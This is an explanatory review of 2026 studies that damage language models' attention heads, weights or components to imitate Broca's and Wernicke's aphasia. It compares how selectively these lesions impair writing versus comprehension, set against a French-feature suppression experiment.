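Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly, ungrammatically and with effort, but still understand language relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Broca's aphasia is a natural comparison for a model that understands French but can't write it.

The comparison also goes further than the French experiment, because a patient with Broca's aphasia has trouble producing language in general, while a model that stops writing French can switch to English. If damage to a language model impaired its writing in every language but left its comprehension intact, the separation between the two abilities would not depend on having another language to switch to.

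*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model sound like a person with aphasia. The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also included examples of machine-like failures, such as endless repetition, so that the classifier wouldn't label these as aphasia. It classified 83.3% of new transcripts correctly.

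They then gave the same two tasks to 11 models. For each type of aphasia, they chose heads in three steps:

1. They switched off one head at a time and ranked the heads by how strongly the resulting text resembled the target type.
2. They switched off heads together in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 0.5.
3. They put back any heads they could without bringing the probability down to 0.5 or lower.

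The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type. In Llama-2-13B-chat, damaging 101 attention heads reduced a fluent Cinderella story to a few broken phrases. The damaged model still said it knew the story, but this is not a sign of intact comprehension, because if the undamaged model said "yes" when asked whether it knew Cinderella, the researchers kept the damaged model's story only if that model said "yes" too.

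A separate test suggests that comprehension suffered. The models with lesions answered a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the same models without lesions. On two MMLU subjects, the log-probability of the right answer fell by a median of 0.89, so its probability fell to about 41% of its original value ($e^{-0.89} \approx 0.41$). Suppressing the French feature, in contrast, did not lower the MMLU score.

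The short questions test writing as well as comprehension. Repeating a phrase requires writing it, and a model that writes badly may fail to give an answer it knows. Scoring fixed answers by their probability would have reduced this problem, but the MMLU result uses probabilities and also shows substantial damage.

The timing of the damage also matters. When the researchers restored the heads while the model read the prompt and switched them off only while it wrote its answer, the text no longer resembled the target type in 53 of the 54 cases. The lesion's apparent effect on speech therefore came largely from how the model processed the request. Comparing suppression of the French feature at the prompt with suppression only at the generated tokens would show whether its effect on writing also begins during reading.

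### Lesions for opposite symptoms overlap

The lesions that imitate Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia involve many of the same attention heads, which we would not expect if the model had separate mechanisms for grammatical speech and meaningful speech. For the same model and task, the two lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller one. Across all the pairs, the overlap was three times what chance would give. If removing a head made a model sound more like one type of aphasia, removing it usually made the model sound more like the other too.

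The type of aphasia also did not carry over to new questions. The models' language was still impaired, but only 1 of 184 scored answers resembled the type that the search had targeted. The search apparently found heads that led the classifier to label one particular answer as that type. A researcher who picks a French feature by testing it on a few prompts similarly risks choosing one whose effect does not carry over to others.

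Adding a direction to the model's activity worked better on new prompts. The researchers calculated each direction by subtracting the average activity on healthy speakers' transcripts from the average on patients' transcripts. With the Broca direction added, experts judged 65% of the answers to new prompts to be Broca-like, excluding machine-like failures. The figure for the Wernicke direction was 63%. But the two directions were very similar, with median cosines of 0.79 to 0.90, so most of what they changed was common to both types of aphasia.

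The researchers also tried to repair the lesions by removing the relevant aphasia direction. This stopped the text from resembling the target type in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the answers became machine-like failures rather than normal speech. Removing random directions stopped the resemblance almost as often. Making a symptom disappear is therefore poor evidence of recovery. Xiang and colleagues set a much higher standard by requiring the model to give correct answers again, which random interference would rarely achieve.

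### Do damaged models resemble patients?

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that damaged models can reproduce forms of aphasia. They studied OLMo and OLMoE, a related model in which each token uses only some of many small "expert" networks. They fine-tuned the models on transcripts of patients with each type of aphasia to find the components most involved in producing such speech. They then damaged up to 2% of the components in the original models.

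On an adapted clinical test, the intact models scored about 94 out of 100, just above the threshold for aphasia. Damaging the selected components lowered the score more than damaging the same number at random. In OLMoE, damage aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered it more than damage aimed at Broca's. In OLMo, the two kinds of damage led to similar scores.

The score combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. A fall in the total could come from any of them, so it can't show whether a model understands better than it speaks. In one published example, OLMoE with Broca-type damage answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes", but this is only suggestive.

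*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. The researchers zeroed between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix in one layer at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the symptoms in 112,426 model outputs and in 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia.

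| Symptom | Human samples | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set that speech-language experts marked by hand, 50 of 306 human samples but none of the 255 model outputs fitted a rule for the classical types of aphasia.

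The two groups disagree more about what counts as a resemblance to aphasia than about the data. Roll and colleagues agree that some lesions resemble some types of aphasia more than others, but consider these similarities small compared with the differences. Wang and colleagues selected components using patients' speech and measured an overall score, while Roll and colleagues damaged the models systematically and compared whole patterns of symptoms. An overall score can fall to a patient's level for different reasons. Roll and colleagues' approach is more informative about production and comprehension because it at least keeps the symptoms separate.

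*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), a study of picture naming, falls between these positions. Yang and colleagues added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text, and compared its responses to 175 pictures with those of 88 patients. For six of eight categories of response, including correct answers and errors of meaning, pictures that tended to elicit that response from patients also tended to elicit it from the model (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). This was not true of two kinds of error that depend on the sounds of words, which the model doesn't represent. The study tested only naming, so the damaged model may share some of the patients' errors without sharing their preserved comprehension.

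### Selectivity compared

| Intervention | Effect on production | Effect on comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing one French feature in Gemma 3 | stops French | French comprehension intact |
| Switching off about 6,000 French neurons in Llama 2 70B | much worse French, worse Spanish | not tested separately |
| Switching off 1,000 output-side neurons in Llama 3 8B | often gibberish, sometimes another language | preserved in at least some cases |
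| Switching off attention heads in 11 models | aphasia-like text on the chosen task | 4 of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 when intact |

In these results, suppressing a single feature is by far the most selective intervention, perhaps partly because it is a smaller edit. Removing one direction in one layer leaves most of the model's activity in place, while removing a hundred attention heads also removes whatever they contribute to reading.

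The studies also have different goals. Making a model speak like a patient with aphasia requires impairing its language without leaving it another language to switch to, which probably takes more extensive damage. The aphasia results therefore don't contradict the French study, but they don't support the broader idea that writing in general is easy to separate from understanding.

The models and tests differ too much to rank the methods reliably from the table. The intact models in the attention-head study already failed nearly half of the short questions, whereas the French study used a model that could read French. A fairer comparison would apply all the interventions to the same Gemma 3 model, adjust each until it reduced French writing by the same amount, and then give the model the same French reading test.
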